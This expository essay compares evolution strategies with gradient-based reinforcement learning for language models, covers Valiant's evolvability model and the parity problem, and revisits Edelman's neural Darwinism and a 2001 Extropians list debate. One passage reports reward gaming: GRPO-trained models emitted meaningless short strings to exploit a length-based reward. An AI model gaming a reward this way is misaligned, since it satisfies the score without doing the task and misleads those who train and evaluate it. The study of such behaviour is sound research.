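An evolution strategy also gets only one number, the score, from each variant, while a backward pass gives one number per weight. Salimans and colleagues used this to reduce communication between computers. If all the computers in a group use the same random number generators, each can reconstruct the others' variants and needs to send only its scores, instead of the millions of numbers in a gradient.

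### From video games to language models

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested evolution strategies on video games and simulated robots in 2017. They compared their results on 51 Atari games with published results for A3C, a reinforcement learning method. The evolution strategy scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. It used a billion frames of play per game, compared with 320 million for A3C, but about the same computation, because it needed no backward pass. Training took about an hour per game on 720 processors, compared with a day for A3C.

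In the robot tasks, the efficiency of blind variation depended heavily on the problem. To match the final performance of TRPO, another reinforcement learning method, the evolution strategy needed nearly eight times as much experience to make a two-legged figure walk, but less than a third as much to make a simulated swimmer swim. Training a humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. The method that needs the least total work may therefore not be the one that finishes first.

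These networks had at most a few million weights, and according to Qiu and colleagues, Salimans's group used 10,000 variants per step. Researchers generally assumed that the method would not work for language models with billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues tried it on such models with only 30 variants. They trained seven models on Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared the results with those of two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO generates a group of answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. The table shows the percentage of problems that five of the seven models solved.

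| Model and number of weights | Before training | PPO | GRPO (better of two versions) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods used the same number of scored answers. In most cases, the evolution strategy needed less than a fifth of them to match reinforcement learning's final score. It raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across the seven models, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO.

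Such a large advantage may be specific to this setup. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a newer Qwen model with four billion weights on four tasks, again with 30 variants per step. The gap between the two methods was much smaller.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 steps | Evolution strategy, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
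| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

GRPO reached 74.5% on Countdown here, far above its scores in the earlier experiment. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and to the starting model, so part of the gap Qiu and colleagues found may have come from runs in which it worked badly. However, they tuned its settings for each model, while their evolution strategy used the same settings throughout.

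Training with few variants still takes many trials. In one experiment in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), 30 variants each answered 800 problems at each of 500 steps, for a total of 12 million answers.

Programmers have also found ways to create each variant with less computation. In a network layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a random change to every weight takes almost 17 million random numbers. EGGROLL, the method described in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), builds the change by multiplying two thin matrices. In the simplest case these are a column and a row, which take only 8,192 random numbers. Using a simplified model of the error, Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that the shortcut adds about 0.1% to the variance of the result at this width. They tested an improved version on models with up to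 14 billion weights, but compared it with EGGROLL, not with reinforcement learning.

Evolution strategies also suit some goals that are awkward for gradients. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to train a model whose score depends on how its answers to two questions relate, where the second question is about its own knowledge. This goal is awkward for ordinary gradient training because that works through examples one at a time, while an evolution strategy needs only a score for the whole network.

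### Why thirty variants can be enough

For a model with n = seven billion weights and N = 30 variants, √(N/n) is about 1/15,000, so for every unit the weights move in the useful direction, they move about 15,000 units at right angles to it. Dailey and colleagues reach the same figure. *Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from this near-orthogonality that evolution strategies applied directly to all the weights of large language models are ineffective and unstable, and proposes searching a much smaller space of promising directions.

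The geometry is right, but the conclusion goes too far, because moving sideways does little harm if the ground there is flat. Dailey and colleagues give a formula for the expected gain from one step, which in simplified form is

gain ≈ progress along the gradient − (α²/2N) × C.

Here C is the curvature summed over all directions, and the progress term does not depend on the number of variants. C grows with the number of weights in the round bowl, where every direction curves, but it can stay small even with billions of weights if only a few directions curve. Once N is large enough to make the second term small, more variants add almost nothing. In tests on a language model, the gain per step levelled off at about 30 variants.

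Earlier training may explain why language models have so many flat directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small number of combined settings could adapt such models about as well as adjusting every weight. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme result, in which researchers taught a model mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 parameters. But these models had first learned language from vast amounts of text by gradient descent, and the evolution strategies only adjusted the resulting networks. The experiments therefore do not show that selection could build such a network from random weights in a reasonable time. Dailey and colleagues did train a network from random weights with only 16 variants per step, but it had just 60,000 weights and recognised handwritten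 digits.

They also found that for most of the training, all 30 variants scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. Plain selection cannot explain this, since under Rechenberg's 1965 rule the search would have stopped at that point.

The explanation depends on the size of the steps. In a space with billions of dimensions, random steps of this kind all have almost exactly the same length, so near a good set of weights they all lower the score by about the same amount. The formula uses only the differences between the scores, which still show which steps went slightly uphill and which slightly downhill. Smaller steps produced some variants better than the parent, but training was slower because irregularities in the scoring could hide such small differences.

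In another test, Dailey and colleagues took only the best of the 30 steps, shrank it and applied it to the parent. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average. Bad variants therefore provide useful information, and an evolution strategy that uses that information is more like measuring the slope than running a contest between networks. It is still blind in Cziko's sense, because nothing about the task influences which variants the program tries.

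The score has to be fine enough to provide this information, as it was for Thompson's circuit. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a single pair of opposite variants can be enough if the score changes smoothly with the probabilities the model gives to the right words. If the program only marks answers right or wrong, the variants in most small populations get nearly identical scores and training stalls. Converting the scores to z-scores can make this worse, because with two variants the z-scores are always 1 and −1, no matter how much better one network is than the other.

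### Equal scores, different networks

Hoy and colleagues compared the weights of networks with similar scores. After the first task, the evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. Nearly all of this distance was random drift. In flat directions, each step adds a random displacement, and after T steps the total distance should be about

α√(Tn/N).

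With α = 0.00075, T = 100, four billion weights and 30 variants, this gives a distance of 87. The measured distance was 87.28, compared with 1.00 for GRPO.

The drift made little difference to performance on the task itself. Hoy and colleagues mixed the two networks' weights in various proportions, and the mixtures worked about as well as the originals. But the drift did affect other abilities. When they trained the four-billion-weight model on all four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Instruction-following rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

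In a smaller Llama model, the Countdown score fell from 37.4% just after training on that task to 20.3% after training on the other three. With GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. These figures come from a single run of each method, and results for the Qwen model varied a good deal between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, someone who plans to train a model further has a reason to ask how it was trained before, because two models that score equally on a task now may not do so after more training.

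The training method also affected how models got their scores. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. The evolution strategy scored about as high without producing such strings, even though it had no penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it favours regions of weights where most nearby networks do well, and that a trick is less likely to survive small changes to all the weights. This is plausible and resembles Thompson's idea about why evolved circuits tolerate faults, but the experiment covered only one model and a simple reward.

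Salimans and colleagues had also seen differences in behaviour. With their evolution strategy, the humanoid learned many ways of walking, including sideways and backwards, which they never observed with TRPO. A score for distance covered would not show this difference, but an engineer who wanted a robot to carry a tray would notice it.

### Variants from a model that knows the subject

Selection is much faster when the variants are likely to be good. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps a store of programs and their test scores. Its language models receive some of these programs and propose changes, and the system adds the better results to the store for later use. AlphaEvolve shortened the description of an arithmetic circuit this way.

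Blind mutation would have almost no chance of finding many of these changes. Suppose an improvement requires 20 particular characters in a row, and each could be any of 95. A random string has one chance in about 10³⁹ of being right, and most partly correct versions would not run, so selection could not build up the change one character at a time. A language model has been trained on a great deal of working code and can write the whole line at once.

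The models' proposals draw on a wide range of written knowledge, but the models still cannot predict which proposals will succeed, so each has to be tested. DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, where the earlier system FunSearch used millions. One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

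DeepMind's tests also suggest that selection contributes to the results. Performance got worse when the researchers removed the evolutionary loop and had the models propose changes to the original program every time, and also when the prompts left out background information about the problem. AlphaEvolve therefore finds programs by selection, although the knowledge behind its variants comes from gradient descent on text that people wrote. It works only on problems for which someone can write an automatic test.

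### Which rules can selection find?

A slow method may still solve a problem eventually, but some problems give selection no guidance at all. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model for distinguishing these problems from ones that do guide selection. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) describes the model in detail. In the model, an organism faces situations described by n yes-or-no conditions, and for each situation one of two responses is right. Its genes encode a rule for choosing between them. The rule's performance is its average score, with +1 for each right response and −1 for each wrong one. A rule that is always right has performance 1, and one that is right half the time has performance 0.

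Each generation has three steps.

1. The current rule produces a pool of mutants, by any random procedure that a computer could carry out efficiently.
2. Each rule faces a sample of situations, which gives an estimate of its performance.
3. If some mutants are better than the current rule by at least a fixed margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant with about the same performance does.

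Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any rule in the class from any starting point. The number of generations, the size of the pool and the number of situations may grow only as fast as some fixed power of n and of the accuracy required, and the margin must not be too small. A process that needs 2ⁿ mutants does not count, because doubling n from 40 to 80 would multiply the number of mutants by about a trillion.

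In 2008, Vitaly Feldman proved that the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned by a learner that can only propose a rule and receive an approximate figure for how well it correlates with the right one. The learner never sees an individual situation with its right response.

One direction of the proof is easy, because such a learner can imitate evolution by asking for the performance of each mutant. For the other direction, Feldman designed mutations that make evolution imitate the learner. Each of the learner's questions can be reduced to whether a correlation exceeds some threshold. One variant wins if the answer is yes and another if it is no, so the winner's genes record the answer.

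### Forty switches and a light

Suppose a row of 40 switches controls a light. Some of the switches matter and the others do nothing. The light is on if an odd number of the switches that matter are up, which mathematicians call a parity rule. Each switch may or may not matter, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible rules.

If all settings of the switches are equally likely, every wrong rule predicts the light correctly exactly half the time, however few switches it is wrong about. A rule that is right about 39 switches and wrong only about the last gives the right answer whenever that switch is down and the wrong answer whenever it is up. A rule with more mistakes is right whenever an even number of the switches it is wrong about are up, which is also half the time.

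Wrong tries then give no clue to how close they are, so selection can only try rules until it finds the right one. That takes about half a trillion tries on average, or just over six days at a million tries per second. With 80 switches, it would take about 19 billion years at the same speed.

Mutants of another form would hardly help. The squares of any rule's correlations with all the parity rules add up to 1, so no rule can have a correlation above 0.01 with more than 10,000 of them. If selection requires a correlation of that size, each mutant can guide the search for at most about one in 100 million of the possible parity rules.

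Algebra solves the problem easily. Write c₁ for 1 if the first switch matters and 0 if it does not, and so on for the others. Each observation of the switches and the light then gives an equation, in which only odd and even count, so that 1 + 1 = 0. With three switches, three observations might give:

- switches 1 and 2 up, light on: c₁ + c₂ = 1
- switches 2 and 3 up, light on: c₂ + c₃ = 1
- all three up, light off: c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0

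Subtracting the first equation from the third gives c₃ = 1, since −1 is the same as 1 when all that matters is whether a number is odd or even. The second equation then gives c₂ = 0, and the first gives c₁ = 1, so switches 1 and 3 matter. The same procedure, called Gaussian elimination, works for 40 switches. It needs at least 40 observations, and 50 random ones are enough about 99.9% of the time. A computer finishes the arithmetic in a fraction of a second.

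The observations contain all the information needed, but averaging them into a score loses it. A person who sees each setting together with the light can combine observations, while selection depends only on how often each rule was right.

The practical difference here is between methods that use averages over many examples and methods that use exact relations between examples. Evolution strategies and gradient descent are both in the first group. Reyzin explains that a noisy version of gradient descent, like selection, relies only on averages, and the parity result applies to any such method. A network trained this way would have as much trouble with the 40 switches as an evolving population.

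Their reach does differ for some other rules, such as those that add up weighted evidence and answer yes if the total passes a threshold, as a bank might do when it scores a loan application. Feldman showed in 2011 that when learners don't know how often each situation occurs, those who can ask only for correlations cannot learn all such rules, while those who can ask for other averages can. If the frequencies are known in advance, both kinds of learner can learn the same rules, because every other average can be worked out from correlations and the known frequencies.

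Algebra is sensitive to errors in the observations. If one observation in ten records the light wrongly, 40 observations are all correct only about 1.5% of the time, and a single error usually ruins the solution. With 40 switches, a computer can try different sets of observations until a solution fits, but the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of switches. Nobody knows an efficient method for large parity problems with errors, and cryptographers have proposed codes that rely on this. Methods based on averages tolerate random errors well, because the errors shrink every correlation by the same proportion. When a rule gives partial credit and the observations are unreliable, selection may be the better choice.

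### What natural evolution may escape

The parity result depends on all settings being equally likely, which is rare in nature. If each switch is up only 1% of the time, a rule that is wrong about 20 switches is right 83.4% of the time, and one that is wrong about 19 is right 84.1% of the time. Each correction raises the score slightly, so selection can find the rule one switch at a time.

It also assumes a single goal with no useful steps on the way. Suppose an organism first benefits from tracking one of the switches, then from tracking that one and another together, and so on. At each stage, selection only has to find the next switch, so the whole search takes at most 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 tries. Kashtan and Alon's circuits benefited from related goals in much the same way.

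Other changes to Valiant's model make less difference. The basic model leaves out sexual reproduction, but in 2011 Varun Kanade showed that recombination corresponds to asking many correlation questions at once. This can greatly reduce the number of generations, but evolution can still learn only from correlations. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) shows that Feldman's equivalence still holds if the right rule changes slowly while the population evolves.

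For animals, the most important assumption is that the genes must encode the rule itself. Genes can instead build a brain that learns during the animal's life, from individual observations that natural selection does not preserve. No human population has evolved a rule for a particular row of 40 switches, but people can write down 50 observations and solve the equations.

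## The brain: Edelman against the functionalists

The human brain evolved by natural selection, and Gerald Edelman argued that it also learns by selection. The second claim does not follow from the first. Edelman had shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in medicine for discoveries about the structure of antibodies, and he saw a parallel with the immune system, which has cells that fit an invader before it arrives. In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), he proposed that the brain likewise produces a great variety of circuits and then strengthens the useful ones. He concluded that the brain is not a computer. Functionalists disagreed because they thought a computer could in principle do whatever the brain's circuits do.

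### Neuronal group selection

The process starts with the growth of many varied circuits, mostly before birth. Edelman thought that development produces a population of neuronal groups, each with hundreds or thousands of strongly connected neurons. The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons and roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another. Naming the target of each synapse would take about 34 bits, or 3.4 × 10¹⁵ bits in total, more than half a million times what the genome can hold. Instead, genes affect how cells divide, move, stick together, branch and die, and the resulting wiring differs even between water fleas cloned from one mother. But a short set of growth rules might still produce useful circuits directly, so the genome's inability to hold a complete wiring list is not by itself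 evidence for selection.

Experience then strengthens some groups more than others. If each group has a 1% chance of responding to a new pattern, the chance that at least one responds is 63% with 100 groups and more than 99.99% with 1,000. The brain also needs a way to tell which responses are useful. Edelman proposed that inherited preferences, which he called values, do this. When something important happens, such as an infant getting food, certain cells deep in the brain release chemicals over a wide area. These chemicals help strengthen the synapses that have just been active.

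The last step is reentry, the exchange of signals between maps. A map is a sheet of neurons that responds to one kind of feature, such as colour, movement or touch, and many parallel fibres connect the maps in both directions. If groups in two maps are often active together, the connections between them strengthen. The brain thus comes to treat a colour, a movement and a feel as belonging to one object, without needing a central part to compare the maps.

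A B cell that fits an antigen divides and passes on its form, but a successful neuronal group only gets stronger. Edelman's theory is still selectionist, but a good circuit has no offspring that could vary further, so the brain would lack much of what makes cumulative selection effective. Chrisantha Fernando and Eörs Szathmáry later proposed ways in which neurons might copy patterns of connections, which would fill this gap.

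### Edelman's case against the computer

Jim Fehlinger, who called himself a layman, posted a six-part summary of Edelman's books to the Extropians mailing list in June 2000. Fehlinger (2000) writes in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (5 of 6)* that Edelman's main contrast was between how computers and brains get their categories. Programmers define a computer's categories in advance, with fixed boundaries. A brain has to sort an unlabeled world, and its categories emerge with fuzzy boundaries from unpredictable variation in both its circuits and the signals it receives.

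In *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* (1992), Edelman used this contrast against a well-known argument for functionalism. The argument starts from the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure, however it is built. If the mind is such a procedure, psychologists can study the procedure and ignore the brain.

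In a passage that Fehlinger later quoted at length, Edelman gave several reasons for doubting this. Brains vary enormously in structure between individuals. A Turing machine's tape has clearly marked symbols from a finite set, while an animal's physical and social surroundings are open-ended, and nobody can fully describe them in advance. The meaning of a word also depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. Edelman took this last point from Hilary Putnam, the philosopher who first formulated functionalism and later rejected it.

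Individual variation is a weak reason, because neural networks on ordinary computers also differ from one another after training. The world's lack of labels is a better reason, since it helps explain why programs with handwritten categories often failed in situations their programmers had not expected.

Edelman thought conscious machines were possible, though he expected "severe (but not unique) constraints" on their design, in a passage Fehlinger also quoted. At a meeting in La Jolla, California, in 2006, he described a series of steps towards building one. He apparently never published this plan, but *Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact* (Krichmar, 2021) reconstructs it from notes taken at the meeting.

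In *A Universe of Consciousness* (2000), Edelman and Giulio Tononi made the bolder conjecture that organisms and artifacts come in only two fundamental kinds, Turing machines and selectional systems. In the passage Fehlinger quotes, they add that discovering a third way of patterning thought would be a momentous event in philosophy. But their two kinds overlap, since a genetic algorithm is a selectional system that runs on an ordinary computer. Ellerman's generative mechanisms are also a candidate for a third way.

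### Do neuronal groups exist?

Francis Crick, who had turned from DNA to neuroscience, and the vision scientist Horace Barlow attacked the idea of neuronal groups. Fehlinger, drawing on Edelman's own account, reports that Crick saw little evidence that neurons form such groups, thought the brain's maps could work together without group selection, and found no worthwhile comparison between natural selection and the developing brain. Crick also warned against relying on reentry, because it is hard to find a brain pathway that does not eventually lead back to where it started.

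Edelman cited animal experiments as evidence for the groups. Michael Merzenich and colleagues had cut a nerve that served part of the hand in adult monkeys. The area of cortex that had responded to touch there came to respond to neighbouring skin instead, and the new map again had orderly borders. Edelman argued that groups had competed for the area, and that existing connections that had been too weak to matter took over. In 1989 Charles Gray and Wolf Singer reported that neurons in a cat's visual cortex fired in step, about 40 times a second, when the animal saw a moving bar. Edelman took this as a sign that groups act as units and that reentry links them.

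Both results fit the theory, but neither requires it. Neurons can fire in synchrony without the brain having selected them as a unit, and a map can also change because individual synapses strengthen or because new branches grow.

Edelman answered the objection about evolution by treating natural selection as one example of a more general principle, which the immune system and the brain also follow through different mechanisms. On this view, neurons do not have to reproduce for the principle to apply to them. But a more general principle predicts less about what neurons in particular will do.

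### Selection on a computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw a conflict between Edelman's theory and the Darwin series of automata that Edelman's group built to demonstrate it. In Darwin IV, a computer simulated the nervous system of a small robot that learned to respond to coloured objects. According to the journalist John Horgan, whom Fehlinger quotes, Dennett regarded the model as an ordinary neural network and reentry as ordinary feedback. Dennett also argued that anyone who uses a robot to prove a theory of the brain must already believe that the brain is a computer.

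That last inference is too quick, since meteorologists simulate storms on computers without believing that storms are computers. Still, Darwin IV was a selectional system running on a computer, so Edelman could not treat selectional systems and computers as opposites. Dennett's other criticism was harder to answer. He thought nobody would know what reentrant circuits could do until someone built them into a complete model of a mind and tested it.

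Edelman told Horgan that Darwin IV was not a computer in the sense of a machine driven by algorithms. He said it had no goals, only values, such as that red is good and blue is bad. Programmers might make a robot do the same things, but in Edelman's view they would only be faking biological behaviour. He said that if a random fault scrambled a line of Darwin IV's code, it would correct itself like a wounded organism, while the programmed robot would stop working. Horgan observed that all neural networks, and many conventional programs, can recover from such faults.

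Fehlinger admired Edelman's theory but doubted that the line between selection and instruction stays clear once people build the system. Designers choose the robot's body, the size of its repertoire and, above all, its values. The value "red is good" leaves the robot much to learn, but "sort the red blocks into the left-hand box" would nearly specify the finished behaviour. Fehlinger thought that only building and observing such systems could show the point at which choosing a value becomes programming a category.

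### Growth as well as pruning

Experience may also build new circuits, which would challenge selection more directly. Quartz and Sejnowski (1997), in *The neural basis of cognitive development*, called this view neural constructivism. They argued that neural activity driven by the environment guides the growth of the brain's connections, so the structures a child uses to represent the world become more complex as it learns. This is closer to instruction than to selection, although the neurons' own growth rules also affect the result.

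They used "selectionism" for any theory in which the brain first overproduces connections and then eliminates some. Jean-Pierre Changeux and Stanislas Dehaene held a strict version, in which activity creates no new connections and only helps eliminate existing ones. Edelman's theory is less strict, because experience also strengthens synapses, but it too depends on a varied stock of pre-existing circuits.

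The most influential evidence for overproduction came from Pasko Rakic's group, which in 1986 measured the density of synapses in several areas of the cortex in rhesus monkeys. In every area, the density peaked between two and four months of age and then fell steeply. Rakic's group inferred that if experience affects the number of synapses, it does so by determining which survive, not by causing new ones to form.

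Quartz and Sejnowski pointed to later results that did not fit. In 1994 Rakic and colleagues published a larger study of the prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning. Synapse density there peaked at about two months but did not begin to fall until puberty, then declined gradually up to the age of 20. The brain also grows during childhood. If an area grows by 20% and its synapse density stays the same, it has 20% more synapses. So it is hard to argue that young monkeys learn mainly by losing synapses.

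Activity also seems to affect when cells mature. In one layer of the monkey's visual cortex, neighbouring cells that receive different kinds of visual information reached the same stages of development almost four weeks apart. When researchers deprived animals of vision in ways that made the two inputs' activity more similar, the cells matured closer together in time.

These counts do not rule out selection. If an area gains a million synapses each day and loses another million, its density stays constant even though the brain may be selecting among them all the time. Counting synapses in different animals of different ages cannot reveal this turnover. The human evidence was even weaker, because the only published count for human cortex outside the visual areas included no children between one and five.

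### The exchange on the Extropians list

Many members of the Extropians list hoped to overcome human limits through technology, and some expected people to copy their minds into computers one day. In March 2001 one member, Lee Corbin, described functionalism as the view that anything that walks, quacks and acts in every way like a duck is a duck, so anything that acts like a human has human awareness, intelligence and feelings. Fehlinger replied that functionalism instead meant the assumption that the brain runs algorithms that do not depend on its hardware. Like Edelman, he thought this assumption misleading because the brain's abilities depend closely on its physical structure.

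Hal Finney, a programmer, thought this misrepresented functionalists. He argued that the organisation of brain tissue determines which program the brain runs, so a functionalist has good reason to study that organisation in detail. He also believed that the same functional activity in another material would also produce consciousness. After Fehlinger posted Edelman's passage about Turing machines, Finney added that a computer made of "tin cans and string" could in principle run a conscious program. He then answered Edelman point by point.

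| Edelman's reason | Finney's answer |
|---|---|
| Sensory signals are analogue, so there is no finite number of them | Every measuring device, including a cell in the eye, has limited precision |
| The nervous system has no apparent limit on its number of states | Physics limits how much information a brain can store |
| Human behaviour appears indeterminate | Turing machines can approximate this, and quantum computers could replace them if necessary |
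| The world is too open-ended to be a tape | A Turing machine does have a fixed tape, but real computers interact with their surroundings, as brains do |

Fehlinger admitted that he had cringed while typing out some of Edelman's arguments. He thought that the supposed difference in kind between brains and computers was probably one of degree, but he considered that difference very large. He explained that Edelman was arguing against researchers who had hoped to get real intelligence from the right program on a computer that carried out a million instructions a second. Even Edelman accepted that a computer could simulate a brain at a low enough level. Fehlinger concluded that there was no real conflict if everyone agreed on studying real brains.

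Finney thought there was a much better argument against functionalism, which neither Edelman nor Fehlinger had used. There is no agreed rule for deciding when a physical system counts as carrying out a particular computation, so it is unclear which systems a functionalist should regard as having minds.

In April the discussion turned to Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI, a program that would improve itself by understanding and rewriting its own source code. Fehlinger found two incompatible ideas in the plan. In some places Yudkowsky proposed to write as code what evolution had taken millions of years to produce in humans. In others he mocked programs that supposedly understand light bulbs because they store a symbol named "light-bulb", and he wanted the AI to learn concepts through its own senses. Fehlinger suspected that Yudkowsky insisted on source code because his plan for self-improvement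 needed it, and he asked what would follow if the brain had no source code.

Yudkowsky answered with "a resounding 'No'" when asked whether his design was symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, or connectionist AI, which uses networks of simple units. In his model, code produces sensory modalities, such as a visual system. These support concepts, concepts combine into thoughts, and thoughts make up intelligence. To think of a green hot dog, for example, a mind calls up a hot dog in its visual system and then changes the colour.

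Fehlinger answered that the choice between symbols and networks was not his point. He found Yudkowsky's layers too static, whereas in a brain all the levels influence one another until they settle together. He also urged Yudkowsky to take the brain seriously as the only known example of what AI researchers wanted to build, though he did not rule out that a very large computer might one day simulate one. Yudkowsky replied that four layers of behaviour above the code were hardly static, and that he would add another if necessary. He was annoyed by the belief that a single major trick explains intelligence. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) later expanded the model, with deliberation as a separate level above thoughts.

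Yudkowsky had said that a Hopfield network, which settles into stored patterns, could not imagine a triangular light bulb. Anders Sandberg, who worked on neural network models of memory, thought that several connected Hopfield networks might be able to, and that philosophy might be making the problem seem harder than it was.

Finney and Fehlinger also disagreed about whether an AI needs a body. Finney argued that people trapped in paralysed bodies have still learned language fully, so it must be possible to learn enough about the world by being told. He added that independent mechanisms might produce minds able to communicate with ours. Fehlinger thought intelligence probably does require a body. He also cited the psychologist Henry Plotkin, who explained why evolution produced learning. An organism cannot update its genes after conception, so it needs other ways to keep up with a world that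 changes within its lifetime. Plotkin named two, the immune system and the brain.

In these messages, neither Finney nor Yudkowsky argued that selection and instruction make no practical difference when two systems perform equally. Corbin came closest, but he made the stronger claim that equal behaviour means an equal mind, and he was not discussing selection. Finney required the same functional organisation, not just the same outward behaviour.

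Edelman's case combines three claims that need different evidence: that the brain works by selection, that only a selectional system could do what the brain does, and that such a system would differ from an instructed one even if both performed equally well.

### Selection in the brain

Researchers can now watch individual synapses appear and disappear in living animals, and they find both growth and selection. In 2009 Tonghui Xu, Yi Zuo and colleagues trained mice to reach through a slit for a seed. Within an hour, new dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths on which most excitatory synapses sit, had appeared on neurons in the motor cortex. Further training helped these spines survive, while the mice lost some older ones. The survival of some spines and not others looks like selection, but many of the new spines appeared only after training began, so they fail Ellerman's test for selection.

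Other experiments show each process clearly. In 2011 Hyung-Bae Kwon and Bernardo Sabatini released glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, beside a branch of a neuron in young mouse cortex, and a working spine grew at that spot. This is growth guided by a signal, as Quartz and Sejnowski would expect. In 2012 Dorothy Schafer, Beth Stevens and colleagues found that immune cells in the brains of young mice remove synapses, and remove more of those from an eye whose activity the researchers had blocked. Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues examined human prefrontal cortex in 2011 and found two to three times as many spines per length of branch in children as in adults. The excess declined into the third decade of life, so overproduction and pruning occur in people too, but over a much longer period than the early monkey studies had suggested.

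Edelman's choice of the neuronal group as the unit of selection has less support. In 2025 William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama reported that synapses on different branches of the same neuron follow different rules while a mouse learns a movement. Synapses on the upper branches tended to strengthen when they were active together with their neighbours, and those on the lower branches when they were active together with the whole cell. Parts of a single neuron can therefore change separately.

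Also in 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly half a billion synapses and recordings from tens of thousands of its neurons. Neurons that respond to similar things connect to one another more often than expected from their positions alone. Edelman's theory would predict this, but so would almost any theory in which neurons that are active together become connected. A map from a single moment also cannot show whether the brain grew the right connections or removed the wrong ones.

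The brain makes considerable use of selection, but the evidence doesn't support Edelman's view that selection is the general principle that shapes it. His theory also leaves out much of the brain's growth in response to experience.

### Similar abilities without selection

Language models are strong evidence against the claim that only a selectional system could do what the brain does. Their basic training uses gradient descent, which is not selection. They run on ordinary computers, but nobody defines their categories in advance, so Edelman's complaint about programmers does not apply to them. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and models in 2026 can do considerably harder mathematics.

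The models learned from text written by people, whose brains use selection, but this is a weak defense of Edelman's claim. Children also learn language from other people, and the claim was about what kind of system can have these abilities, whoever it learns from. A better defense is that conversation and mathematics are only part of what brains do. Edelman's theory was largely about animals that perceive and move, and success with text does not show that a system without selection could do everything an animal does.

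The models have also changed how the 2001 exchange looks. Finney had suggested that Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense as a large set of logical statements, might have failed because of how it represented the world, not because its aim was wrong. That now seems right, since neural networks have learned much about the world from text alone. Fehlinger's doubt that an AI could get knowledge from surfing the internet now seems mistaken, but he was right to reject logical statements as the basis of intelligence. Yudkowsky had been suspicious of neural networks because people find them hard to understand and modify, which remains true of language models. People can't read their weights as they can source code, although AI systems can improve the programs that train them. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%.

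Fehlinger also predicted that investors would prefer narrower products, because until the technology was well established, developing complex behaviour from simple values would always cost more than specifying a narrower behaviour directly. But investors have been willing to pay for the generality of language models. Developers train these models on a simple criterion, how well they predict the next piece of text, and get a general system that they can adapt to many tasks.

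Children still learn language from far less data than language models do. By the age of 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 100,000 times as much language. Brains and language models therefore do not perform the same in the strictest sense, which includes equal use of resources. But nobody has shown that selection explains the child's advantage. It could also come from seeing and handling what people talk about, or from inheriting a brain that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

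The machines Edelman's group built do not show that selection is better, because they were too small for a fair comparison. Darwin X, from 2005, simulated about 90,000 neurons and 1.4 million connections. It learned to find a hidden platform in a room, much as rats do in a standard memory test.

### Equal performance

Edelman told Horgan that a programmed copy of Darwin IV would be faking. This comes close to saying that a selectional system would differ from a programmed one even if both performed equally well. His example was recovery from a fault, which is part of how a robot performs, so it does not support this view. If the programmed robot recovered equally well, the two would differ only in how they worked and perhaps in whether either was conscious.

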